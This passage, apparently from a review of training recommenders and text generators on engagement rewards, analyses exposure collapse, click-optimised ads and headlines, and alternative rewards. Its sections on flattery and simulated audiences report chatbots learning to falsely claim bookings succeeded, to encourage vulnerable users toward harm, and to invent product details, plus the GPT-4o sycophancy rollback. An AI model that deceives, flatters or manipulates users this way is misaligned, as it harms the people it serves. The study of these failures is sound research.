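### A click model narrowed recommendations most

Most production ranking models predict actions, not the next item, so Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other scorers. The first, GRU4Rec, is an older sequence model. The second, a two-tower model, multiplies a vector for the user's history by a vector for the item. The third, a click model, estimates a separate click probability for each pair of history and item and is the closest to a production ranker.

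| Scorer | Beauty, Semantic IDs | Sports, Semantic IDs | Beauty, Atomic IDs | Sports, Atomic IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 837 | 169 | 544 | 168 |
| GRU4Rec | 864 | 207 | 553 | 180 |
| Two-tower model | 502 | 412 | 503 | 183 |
| Click model | 281 | 43 | 454 | 134 |

The table shows how many different products were ranked first after training on each raw score. Training on the click model's score produced the fewest in every setting. On Sports with Semantic IDs, 19,679 users got 43 different first recommendations, and HR@10 fell from 0.0473 to 0.0352. Centering the score raised the number of first recommendations to 737 without improving accuracy. Standardizing it raised the number to 1,095 and brought HR@10 up to 0.0429. When the click model ranked the catalogue directly, it put 793 different products first.

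This is a warning for platforms, but the click model was trained differently from a production ranker. Li and colleagues had only reviews, so they trained it to distinguish items that a user had reviewed from items drawn at random. Like SASRec, a model trained this way gives frequently reviewed items higher scores. A platform's click model also learns from items that users saw and did not click, so an item's average score should depend more on its click rate than on how often the platform showed it. Li and colleagues' click model was also the least accurate of the four when it ranked the catalogue directly, and a weaker model may simply capture less about individual users' preferences.

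Other kinds of detailed feedback can produce similar narrowing. In *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, using a teacher model that gives the generator a target probability for every possible token instead of a score for each finished item. The resulting generator was more biased towards popular items than generators trained by SFT or GRPO. The teacher gave higher probabilities to the tokens of popular items, so the generator produced those items more often. It rarely produced other items, so they received little feedback.

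### What centering throws away

A high item mean can be a sign of quality. If a sunscreen is good value and suits nearly everyone, SASRec may rightly score it highly for all users. Centering gives a reward of 0 both to an item that scores 3.0 for everyone and to one that scores −2.0 for everyone, so the reward no longer shows which is better. Only the generator's earlier training, and the KL penalty that keeps it close to the model that training produced, would keep it from recommending the worse item.

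*Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) attributes popularity partly to real quality and partly to conformity, people's tendency to follow the crowd against their own taste. Cheng adds exposure, availability and repeat purchases as causes. The item mean reflects all of these influences, so subtracting it removes the useful ones too. In a simulated market, *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017) found that a moderate preference for popular items could raise the average quality of what people chose, as long as they also explored enough. With too little exploration, the same preference amplified early differences in popularity that arose by chance.

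Methods that keep popularity separate may lose less of this information. Cheng trained a model on Alibaba's shopping logs with each item's popularity supplied as a separate term, which left little of it for the rest of the score to represent. This made the model's predictions on new data 0.55% worse on a standard measure of fit, but it lets an engineer choose how much popularity to add back. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (Pembek, Klenitskiy and colleagues, 2026) also uses popularity during training and drops it when ranking. Its method corrects for an item's popularity only where the item is a plausible choice for the user. In tests with SASRec and GRU4Rec on five datasets, it reduced popularity bias and kept or improved accuracy. Neither study used its model as a reward for a generator.

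More variety across users does not necessarily mean that recommendations are more useful, or even more personal. A system that chose each Beauty user's first item at random would put about 6,800 different products in first place, twice as many as SASRec, without using any information about the users. The gains for users with less common tastes are better evidence that the corrections made recommendations more personal, but Li and colleagues measured those gains by predicting past reviews and ran no test with live users.

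Evidence from other recommenders doesn't settle whether users prefer broader recommendations. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a trial in which users clicked on 62.07% of recommendations from a ranking that promoted diversity and 65.37% of those from the standard one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, cites research that found a correlation between consuming a wider range of things and being more satisfied in the long run. Both findings concern the variety that one person sees, whereas exposure collapse concerns variety across people. On 1688, Yi and colleagues reduced the bias toward popular items by training separate teachers for popular and unpopular ones, and the value of goods sold rose by 3.4% in a 15-day live test. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), a study of film and music recommendations, describes a saturation point for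 unfamiliar items that varies from user to user, so promoting such items equally to everyone can help some users and hurt others.

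## What changes when the generator writes text instead of choosing items?

The generator that gave 19,679 users only 43 different first recommendations still recommended real products. A generator that writes advertisements, headlines or chat replies is not limited to a catalogue. It can change how an item appears, what the reader believes about it and, over time, what the reader wants.

Suppose a shop sells a plastic phone case and shows each of two ads to 1,000 people. The accurate ad gets 30 clicks and six sales, all to people who are happy with plastic. The other ad calls the case silicone and gets 40 clicks and eight sales, but four of the buyers send the case back. A model that predicted clicks perfectly would score the false ad a third higher, although the product is the same.

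Researchers have studied this kind of pressure with three sources of reward: logged clicks, simulated audiences and live ratings from users. The sources differ enough that a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

The largest test used a reward model fitted to logs. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, the language model behind a Meta tool that suggests variations of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Earlier versions of the tool used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained by SFT to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads, and AdLlama added reinforcement learning.

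The reward model learned from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. Meta's team kept texts with at least 2,000 showings and formed about 7 million pairs, each with one text that had a higher click rate than the other. The reward model gives each text a score r, and training fits the scores to

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

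This is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to learn scores from comparisons.

The team also tried a pointwise model, which predicts the click rate of one text at a time, and found it worse at ordering similar texts. This is probably because much of an ad's click rate doesn't depend on its wording. If restaurant ads have a click rate of 5% and estate agents' ads 1%, a pointwise model can greatly reduce its error by recognising restaurants, but this doesn't help it choose between two texts for the same restaurant. When a model is trained to compare two such texts, the effect of the type of business cancels out.

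Headline data support this explanation. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used randomised tests in which the news site Upworthy gave the same article different headlines. One of the paper's models scored each headline alone but had a separate term for the article's appeal. It picked the headline with more clicks in 87.4% of pairs, versus 85.5% for a model that read both headlines together. Scoring texts one at a time therefore seems to do little harm, provided training separates the effect of the wording from everything else.

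Meta's reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of held-out pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Noise in the data explains some of the errors. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and each is shown 2,000 times, the worse one gets more clicks about 29% of the time, so even a perfect model would be scored correct on only about 71% of such pairs. Jung and An tested their models only on pairs with a clear difference in clicks, which partly explains their higher figures. Meta's data may also be biased. It was collected with a tool that automatically searches for the best-performing text, so the texts in a pair may not have been shown to comparable people.

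The team then trained AdLlama with PPO to maximise

reward − β × (KL divergence) − α × (length of the text)

The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. PPO reliably raised the reward, but after a certain number of steps the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, which the team attributes to over-optimisation. They used a small set of human comparisons and a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, to help choose which version to deploy. A second model can expose errors specific to the first one's training sample, but not errors that any model would learn from clicks, such as high scores for exaggerated claims.

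In a ten-week A/B test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model. AdLlama raised advertisers' click rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval for the gain of about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads, which suggests that they preferred its text. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so the extra variations could have raised click rates even if the average text was no better.

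Jiang and colleagues call the click rate a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They don't report how the ads affected sales, returns or complaints, or whether anyone checked that the ads were accurate. The test shows that a reward trained on logs can produce more engaging ads on a large platform, but not whether people were glad they clicked.

### Titles for shoppers and descriptions for a recommender

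In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained a product-title generator on clicks without a separate reward model. They showed generated titles to shoppers on the company's shopping platform alongside human-written ones. When a generated title got a higher click rate than the human-written one, they used the two as a training pair for DPO.

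In Chen and colleagues' first attempt, a model trained on 50,000 such pairs beat the human titles only 42.1% of the time. They attribute this to products with few views, and a simple calculation supports their explanation. If two titles both have a true click rate of 3% and each gets 100 views, the generated one will get more clicks by chance about two times in five. Models trained on pairs with at most 100 views ordered only 52.3% of reliable test pairs correctly, compared with 57.6% for models trained on pairs with more than 500 views.

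The engineers then ran each comparison in two identical groups of shoppers and halved a pair's weight if the generated title did not win in both. They also gave more weight to larger gains and had the generator imitate a varied set of successful titles. The resulting system has raised click rates by 1.11% and advertising revenue per thousand showings by 1.02% compared with human-written titles. Chen and colleagues designed these corrections to deal with chance, so a misleading title that reliably attracts clicks would still win in both groups and get full weight.

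Mu and colleagues generate descriptions of live streams at Kuaishou as data for the recommender, which uses them to match streams with users. The descriptions are not written for viewers. The reward comes from a model trained on logs, and Mu and colleagues state that it measures neither factuality nor causal preference. Nine-tenths of the reward is for matching a streamer's audience, and the rest is for having the required format, which a false description can also have.

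Mu and colleagues' largest model raised HR@128 from 6.2% to 8.7% in offline tests, and in a one-week A/B test, 0.265% more users met Kuaishou's standard for effective viewing. In an experiment with a smaller model, increasing the rollouts per stream from 4 to 12 improved every reported measure, but going to 16 made some worse. They suggest over-optimisation as the cause, though they trained only one model at each setting.

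A false description does limited damage in this system. If it says a tea seller sings, the recommender may send music fans to the stream, but they can see what is on and leave. If Kuaishou showed the same text to shoppers as a product description, training would reward the false claim and do nothing to correct it.

### Clickbait

Optimising text for an engagement-based reward caused problems before large language models. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a scorer to tell headlines with many comments from plain machine-written summaries, then used its score to reward a headline generator. Maximising the score produced unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines, so they balanced the reward with training to imitate human text. Researchers often relied on comments at the time because, as *Attractive or Faithful?* (2020) notes, only the platforms had click data.

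Upworthy later released its headline tests, which let researchers train models on real clicks. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, fine-tuned a language model with DPO on pairs of headlines for the same article. Clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. Readers had clicked more on the preferred headlines, and there was no separate reward model to exploit, though Sudhir calls the result reward hacking.

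The result is hard to generalise for two reasons. Upworthy's writers designed their headlines to attract clicks, and *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) calls the archive a clickbait dataset by definition, so a model trained on a more sober newspaper might behave differently. Sudhir's model also overused a few words and stopped using many rarer ones, which suggests that DPO exaggerated whatever distinguished the winning headlines, and readers might not have clicked on the exaggerated versions.

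Some clickbait devices lower clicks. In Jung and An's data, headlines that ask a question get fewer clicks. In one of their examples, a headline that named Batman and ended with a question had a click rate of 0.27%, while a headline for the same article that mentioned only "this superhero" had a rate of 1.20%. The second headline makes readers click to find out who the superhero is, so their clicks aren't a sign that they will value the article.

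As a remedy, Sudhir had a language model propose reasons why one headline beat another, tested them on the data, and used the successful ones to guide the fine-tuning. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, which describes the same method, human evaluators preferred the guided model 38% of the time and the ordinary one 31.5%. The guided model also wrote less clickbait, although the training did not target clickbait directly.

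### Simulated customers and voters

Researchers can use simulated audiences to test for deception that companies would not want to try on their customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between them. The team then fine-tuned each model on the versions that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

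Training made the messages more persuasive, but it also made several kinds of bad behaviour more common, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories.

| Behaviour | Share before training, two models | Average change, life-story audience | Average change, demographic audience |
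|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9%, 2.3% | +29% | +18% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 23.0% | +10% | +19% |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.7%, 5.1% | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging harm in posts | 1.6%, 1.0% | +22% | −6% |
| False claims in posts | 1.7%, 7.8% | +71% | +9% |

Many of the rates for the life-story experiment, shown in the first column, are low, so large relative increases can be small in absolute terms. The most striking result, a 188.6% increase in false posts, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in one model. In the other model, false posts became less common. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

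Populism and misrepresentation increased on average with both audiences, so those results are the most credible. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the case itself, so they could not penalize the seller for inventing a detail. Rewarding clicks has the same weakness, because buyers click before they have seen the product.

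Simulated audiences also differ from real ones. When Jung and An asked an 8-billion-parameter model which of two headlines it would click, its choices matched those of real readers 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. It favoured question headlines, which readers avoid. After training on clicks, the same model matched readers 86.5% of the time. El and Zou tested one of their sales models on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to humans, but the test does not show whether false claims contributed to it.

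### Flattery and manipulation

A chatbot can adapt its text to the person reading it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave worse ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

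In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drug use or violence. Only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging them, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage those vulnerable users and give everyone else sound advice. Suppose a reply earns 1 if it is the kind the user prefers and 0 otherwise. A chatbot that always gives sound advice then earns 0.98 on average, and one that tells the two groups apart earns 1. A difference of 0.02 is easy to miss in an average, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no change in this chatbot.

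The generators trained on SASRec's score learned too little about individual users, whereas this chatbot learned which users it could exploit. Its cues were much clearer, because Williams and colleagues gave the vulnerable users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. The result held when they removed the explicit statement of gullibility, but the users were still simulated and the scenarios were designed to reward manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce such a strategy, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward it.

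The one well-documented case with live ratings is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It does not say whether it fitted a model to the ratings.

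OpenAI had A/B tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. The A/B test wasn't an independent check, since it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward.

The case is good evidence that a reward from real users can contribute to harmful flattery, but OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including any thumbs-up data is risky. Both could be right, because a thumbs-up may only show that the user enjoyed being agreed with.

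### Which preferences should count?

Besides misleading or flattering readers, generated text can change what they want. Suppose someone finishes 80% of the documentaries a service recommends and 50% of the celebrity gossip. After months of enticing descriptions of gossip, they finish 90% of the gossip and 40% of the documentaries. Their engagement with gossip is now higher than their engagement with documentaries was before. Whether the change benefited them depends on whether we judge it by their old preferences, which favored documentaries, or their new ones.

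A ranking model fitted to past behaviour predicts what people do, and people act on whatever preferences they have at the time, so its scores can't show which preferences should count. Freezing the model doesn't help much. Most ranking models take the user's recent history as input, so a frozen model will still score gossip higher once that history fills with gossip.

Simple rules for deciding which preferences count also fail. Counting only the earlier preferences implies that a person who learned to love opera from good programme notes was led astray, while counting only the later ones makes any successful change acceptable. The model of a person as having a reflective and an impulsive self doesn't help, because it takes the reflective self's preferences as given. Considered judgement is a better standard, but persuasive text can change that too.

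One could ask whether people would approve of a change in their preferences if they knew how it came about. Most would probably accept the programme notes and object to a campaign designed to make them easier to please. Logs don't contain this information, so a developer would have to ask people, and their answers may already reflect the change.

The strength of the incentive to influence users depends on how far into the future training counts rewards. GRPO credits each output with its own immediate score, so it doesn't directly reward a generator for making a user easier to please next month. The generator could still change people's preferences as a side effect. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work by Carroll and others that found incentives to influence users in recommenders, and they say it is unclear whether any proposed remedy is enough without unrealistic assumptions. They also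 tried training over as many as ten turns of conversation. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns, but the training was unstable, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

### When persuasion informs

Persuasive text can also make people better off. Suppose the shop's accurate ad left out that the plastic case works with wireless charging. Adding this fact might raise clicks from 30 to 40 and sales from six to eight, with every buyer satisfied. The ad would then earn the same click reward as the one with the false claim about silicone. Training on clicks therefore does harm only to the extent that misleading text gets clicks more easily than useful information does, and developers can try to make it harder to get clicks by misleading people.

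*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) takes this approach. It treats clickbait as an exaggeration of legitimate ways to attract readers, and strengthens a headline's use of them only as far as it stays faithful to the article. A developer could also withhold the reward from any text that fails a truthfulness check, much as Taobao does with tags that miss its minimum scores. Such checks can work fairly well when there is a source to compare with. In a small test against human labels, El and Zou's automatic check caught eight of ten pitches that misrepresented the product and wrongly flagged none of ten accurate ones.

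Fact-checking is less useful when the text misleads without stating anything false. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel given the weather. In another task, the chatbot left out the bad consequences of a risky choice. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in either case, and flattery often contains no factual claim.

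Companies can also restrict what customers train. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election data, OpenAI's service rejected the data, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

Meta's tool also has a human check, because a generated ad runs only if the advertiser selects it. Advertisers know their products and have a commercial reason to reject text that attracts people who won't buy. American law also forbids deceptive sales practices. But advertisers profit from exaggerations that sell, and readers have no part in the review. The AdLlama test didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how many misleading ads the advertisers rejected or ran.

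## What can replace the ranking model's score?

JD.com's gate, per-item centering and pessimistic scoring keep the ranking model's score and correct some of its faults. A developer can also replace the score with another reward, such as what users did, what they say they want, or whether they come back. Every alternative leaves at least one of the three gaps open.

| Reward | Prediction error on logged items | Items the user has never seen | Gap between engagement and benefit |
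|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | None, though single responses are noisy | No reward | Unchanged |
| Match with logged behaviour | None | Count as misses | Unchanged, or smaller if only purchases count |
| Predicted survey answers | Often large | Score may be wrong | Smaller |
| Predicted return visits | Remains | Score may be wrong | Slightly smaller |
| Predicted ideal preferences | Remains | Score may be wrong | Smaller |

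### Rewarding what viewers did

The first OneRec needed a reward model partly because viewers had seen few of its recommendations. Once it handled a quarter of Kuaishou's requests, the engineers had enough viewer responses to train on directly. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes their new reward, which comes mainly from how long people watched.

1. The system groups each user's past videos by length, with wider groups for longer videos.
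2. It compares the new viewing with the same user's past viewings in that group. The percentile is the share of them that lasted no longer than the new one.
3. In each training batch, the quarter of viewings with the highest percentiles get an advantage of +1.
4. Any video the user marked "dislike" gets −1, and everything else gets 0.

Suppose a user has watched 40 videos in the group that covers lengths of 16 to 32 seconds. The user now watches 24 seconds of a 30-second video, longer than 34 of those earlier viewings. The percentile is 34/40 = 0.85, which is probably enough for a +1. Watching 24 seconds of a ten-minute video would probably get no reward, because most viewings in its group last longer.

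This removes most of the advantage that long videos have in raw watch time. Some remains within each group, since watching 18 seconds of a 31-second video outranks watching all of a 17-second one. The percentile also compares each person's viewing only with their own, so the top quarter of a month's viewing earns about the same reward whether the person enjoyed that month's viewing or regrets it.

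The "dislike" penalty can make training unstable. An ordinary update multiplies the gradient of p, the generator's probability for a token, by 1/p. If p is 0.001 for a disliked video, that factor is 1,000. When the older recommender chose the video, the engineers have no record of how likely the generator was to propose it, so they set the old probability equal to the current one. The ratio that clipping limits is then always 1, so clipping doesn't help. Their method, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization, replaces the factor for disliked videos with 1/(1 − p), which is about 1 when p is 0.001.

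The source of the responses mattered a great deal. Training only on responses to the older recommender's choices raised time in the main Kuaishou app by 0.165% over the first OneRec, but comments fell 5.0% and videos viewed fell 0.9%. Including responses to OneRec's own recommendations, with about the same amount of data, raised time in the app by 0.227%, comments by 6.4% and videos viewed by 0.7%.

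They then compared three ways of training OneRec-V2: using a reward model (as the first OneRec did), direct feedback, or both. All the figures are changes from the first OneRec, so they include the effect of a new network architecture. Only the differences between columns reflect the reward.

| Measure | Kuaishou: reward model | Kuaishou: feedback | Kuaishou: both | Lite: reward model | Lite: feedback | Lite: both |
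|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

The reward model, which combines several kinds of response, raised likes and comments far more than the watch-time reward did in both apps. The watch-time reward did slightly better on time in the app, but that difference is too small to trust because two runs of the same method differed by more. Kuaishou's engineers describe the feedback version as the same setup they used in the earlier test, but it gained 0.227% in that test and 0.299% in this one. On Kuaishou Lite, the watch-time reward even raised watch time less than the reward model did.

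The engineers say that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking. They do avoid one form of it, because a generator cannot exploit a prediction error when the reward contains no prediction. But a video that withholds its promised answer until the last seconds does hold people longer, so it still earns a higher reward. The "dislike" button identifies such videos only when viewers press it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, cites a Facebook analysis which found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

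Direct feedback needs no extra generation or scoring, whereas the reward model could score rollouts for only 1% of users. However, a video gets no reward until someone has watched it. Kuaishou deployed only the feedback version, to keep the system simple, and time in the app rose 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite. In a separate test where OneRec-V2 handled all requests, views of cold-start videos, which have little viewing history, fell 44.7% and 36.7% on the two apps. The architecture had also changed, so the new reward may not be the cause, but a reward that depends on past viewing does little to train the generator to recommend new videos.

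### Training without a separate scorer

*OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from JD.com, removes the ranking model from training and instead gives the generator a token specifying the kind of user response wanted. The generator receives this token, which means "click", "add to cart" or "order", before it produces a Semantic ID. During training, the token matches what the user did with the target item. Once the system is deployed, the company chooses the token, so a checkout page might always use "order".

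The token changes which products the generator proposes. When Tang and colleagues set it to "order" for everyone, the hit rate in the top 512 stayed at 53.0% for items users went on to buy, but fell from 43.0% to 34.5% for items they only clicked on. A ranking model that reorders a finished list can't change which products are on it. Pinterest's *PinRec* (2025) offers finer control because its engineers give each kind of action a share of a budget. In one live test, they held 20% of the budget fixed and divided the other 80% between saves and taps in five ways.

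JD.com's generator then goes through a second stage of training, in which it produces several rollouts. Each rollout earns partial credit for the codes that match the target, with earlier codes counting more. If each code counts half as much as the one before, a rollout for a single item that gets the first two of three codes right earns 6/7, or 0.86. Training reinforces only the best rollout, including any wrong codes in it. The generator also learns from a teacher, which is the same network with up to two of the user's future items added to its input. Where the teacher's probabilities are concentrated, the generator learns to favour the codes the teacher rates most likely. Where they are very spread out, it learns to match the whole distribution.

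Tang and colleagues compared this with GRPO-style training on a ranking model's score. In the table, HR@512 is the share of cases in which the generator found at least one item the user engaged with, and Recall@512 is the share of all such items that it found.

| Training | HR@1 | HR@512 | Recall@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, pre-training only | 4.62% | 43.24% | 34.95% |
| Earlier generator, ranking model's score as reward | 5.54% | 43.09% | 36.24% |
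| OxygenREC-v2, supervised training only | 5.52% | 43.65% | 36.20% |
| OxygenREC-v2, full method | 5.64% | 44.14% | 36.39% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the ranking model's score improved the order of the candidates without bringing better ones into the list. HR@512 fell from 43.24% to 43.09%, which fits this conclusion, but the drop is no larger than the sampling error expected with their 102,400 test cases. Recall@512 rose by 1.29 points, so the generator found more of the items that users engaged with. The ranking model's score was more useful here than they suggest, though the full method still did better.

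Much of that advantage came from ordinary supervised training. With every reward and teacher term switched off, OxygenREC-v2 already beat the ranking-model version on HR@512. Adding only the partial-credit reward raised HR@1 from 5.52% to 5.64% and left HR@512 unchanged, and the rest of the advantage came from the teacher.

The live evidence for the second stage is also thin. Five of the six live tests measured the new pre-training, which raised the purchase rate by 1.6% to 4.4%. The sixth tested the second stage. The value of goods sold rose by 4.25%, which was only just significant (p = 0.048), and the purchase rate did not change significantly.

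Without a ranking model, there are no scoring errors for the generator to exploit. But a product that the shopper would have loved but never saw still counts as a miss, as it does under the rule reward. Targeting orders instead of clicks probably brings the reward closer to what benefits the shopper. However, it also favours products the shopper was likely to buy anyway, such as their usual coffee, over new ones, such as a grinder.

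### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

Surveys are the most direct way to include users' own judgements in the reward. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou uses surveys to train a ranking model. Below some videos, the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

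Answers are scarce. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so there is less than one answer per 10,000 views. If each of Kuaishou's 18 billion daily training examples were a view, the company would collect at most 1.8 million answers a day. With 400 million users, the average person would answer about once every 220 days. That is plenty of data for learning which videos satisfy people in general, but very little about what satisfies a particular person.

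To keep the behavioural data from overwhelming these answers, the engineers gave them a small, separate set of parameters and used a form of DPO to align the main model with them. In live tests, the method improved Kuaishou's measures of satisfaction, and the company has deployed it. A generator could then train on the improved score.

The survey answers have their own biases. The question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so nobody rates the videos they abandon at once. People also answer according to how they feel in the moment, which may differ from their considered judgement. To validate the answers, the engineers showed that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video and dissatisfied viewers engaged less. This suggests that people don't answer at random, but it can't show that the survey measures anything engagement doesn't.

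The same difficulty affects *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which proposes a correction for bias in satisfaction labels. In a seven-day test on a short-video platform, adding the correction to Kuaishou's survey-based model improved all the reported measures, which were retention, viewing and interactions such as likes. These results show that the correction raised engagement, but not whether viewers were more satisfied.

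Most platforms can't ask users about every item, so they train a model to predict the answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items, and one reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. The correlation may be low partly because people answer inconsistently. Still, if predictions and answers follow a joint normal distribution, choosing the item with the highest predicted answer out of 16 raises the average answer by only 0.2 × 1.77 = 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a perfect prediction.

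A weak prediction can still be useful if it is used in moderation. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But a generator trained hard against predicted answers is still training against a ranking model, and one with far fewer labels. Cunningham and colleagues add that the same model can work well for cat videos and poorly for politics, so a generator could drift toward topics the model overrates.

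The results also depend on which question is asked. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked whether a post angered the respondent than when they asked whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" did little to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube responded to this with options that ranged from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

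### Working out value from one clear signal

In 2020, Milli and colleagues tried to infer from the log itself whether users valued their Twitter notifications. They treated value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. They chose the "See less often" button as a response with a clear meaning, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

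As an invented example, suppose 2% of people who click on a notification they don't value then press the button, and 0.7% of everyone who clicks presses it. Then 0.7/2 = 35% of clicks were on notifications the user didn't value, so a click implies a 65% chance that the user values the notification. Repeating this calculation for other responses shows how much each is worth as evidence, so the designer does not have to set the weights by hand. In Milli and colleagues' results, a click implied a 65% chance of value, following a link 84% and a reply 93%.

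The result depends heavily on what the designer assumes. People often have to open a notification before they know they dislike it, so clicking makes them more likely to press the button. If the example ignored this and used a rate of 1% for everyone who doesn't value a notification, a click would imply only a 30% chance that the user values it. When Milli and colleagues left the link between clicking and pressing the button out of their real model, the figure for a click fell to 32%, below the 50% they had assumed before seeing any behaviour. They added the link because the first results looked wrong. They also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random, which is surely too strict.

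The method covers everyone who uses the platform and requires few resources once the model exists. As a reward, though, the estimate is still a formula applied to behaviour. When Twitter chose notifications in the usual way, lingering for more than 12 seconds implied a 95% chance of value. A generator rewarded when users linger could find confusing tweets that take 12 seconds to understand. Milli and colleagues give the similar example of video watching, which presumably became weaker evidence of a user's interest once Twitter began to play videos automatically.

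They refused to judge the model by engagement because it was meant to measure something else. Among other checks, they proposed comparing the estimates with survey answers and watching whether more people complain or quit.

### Rewarding people for coming back

Retention seems to be a better measure of benefit than clicks, because people have to decide to return. But it is a poor reward for a single recommendation. If someone opens an app on Thursday after seeing hundreds of items since Monday, the log doesn't record which of them, if any, was the reason they came back.

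Jiang and colleagues at Pinterest used a substitute that they could tie to one item. Their ranking model predicts whether a user will save an image and then go back to it, and Pinterest's weighted sum includes this prediction as a fifth term. A user counts as going back if they tap the saved image within a week, which happens for about 9% of saves, or if they scroll past it in their own collection on the day they saved it, which happens for about 26%. So most of the positive examples probably come from people who glanced at something they had saved a few hours earlier.

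People who went back sooner were active on more days over the following month. Jiang and colleagues caution that going back sooner may not cause the extra activity, since active users tend to return sooner anyway. The 0.1% rise in active users in their live test is better evidence that the new term helped. A generator trained heavily to raise this prediction could still learn to propose attractive images that people save and look at again, even if they never cook the recipe or build the shelf.

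Long experiments can reveal effects that short-term rewards miss. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed many of the quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for one group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, a reward based on the first few weeks would have favoured the clickbait.

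Such experiments are too slow and too few to supply a reward for each rollout. Platforms use them to adjust the weights on quicker signals, but even that is difficult because each set of weights needs its own large, long test. Retention also doesn't measure harm to people who keep returning, which can happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

### What people would ideally read
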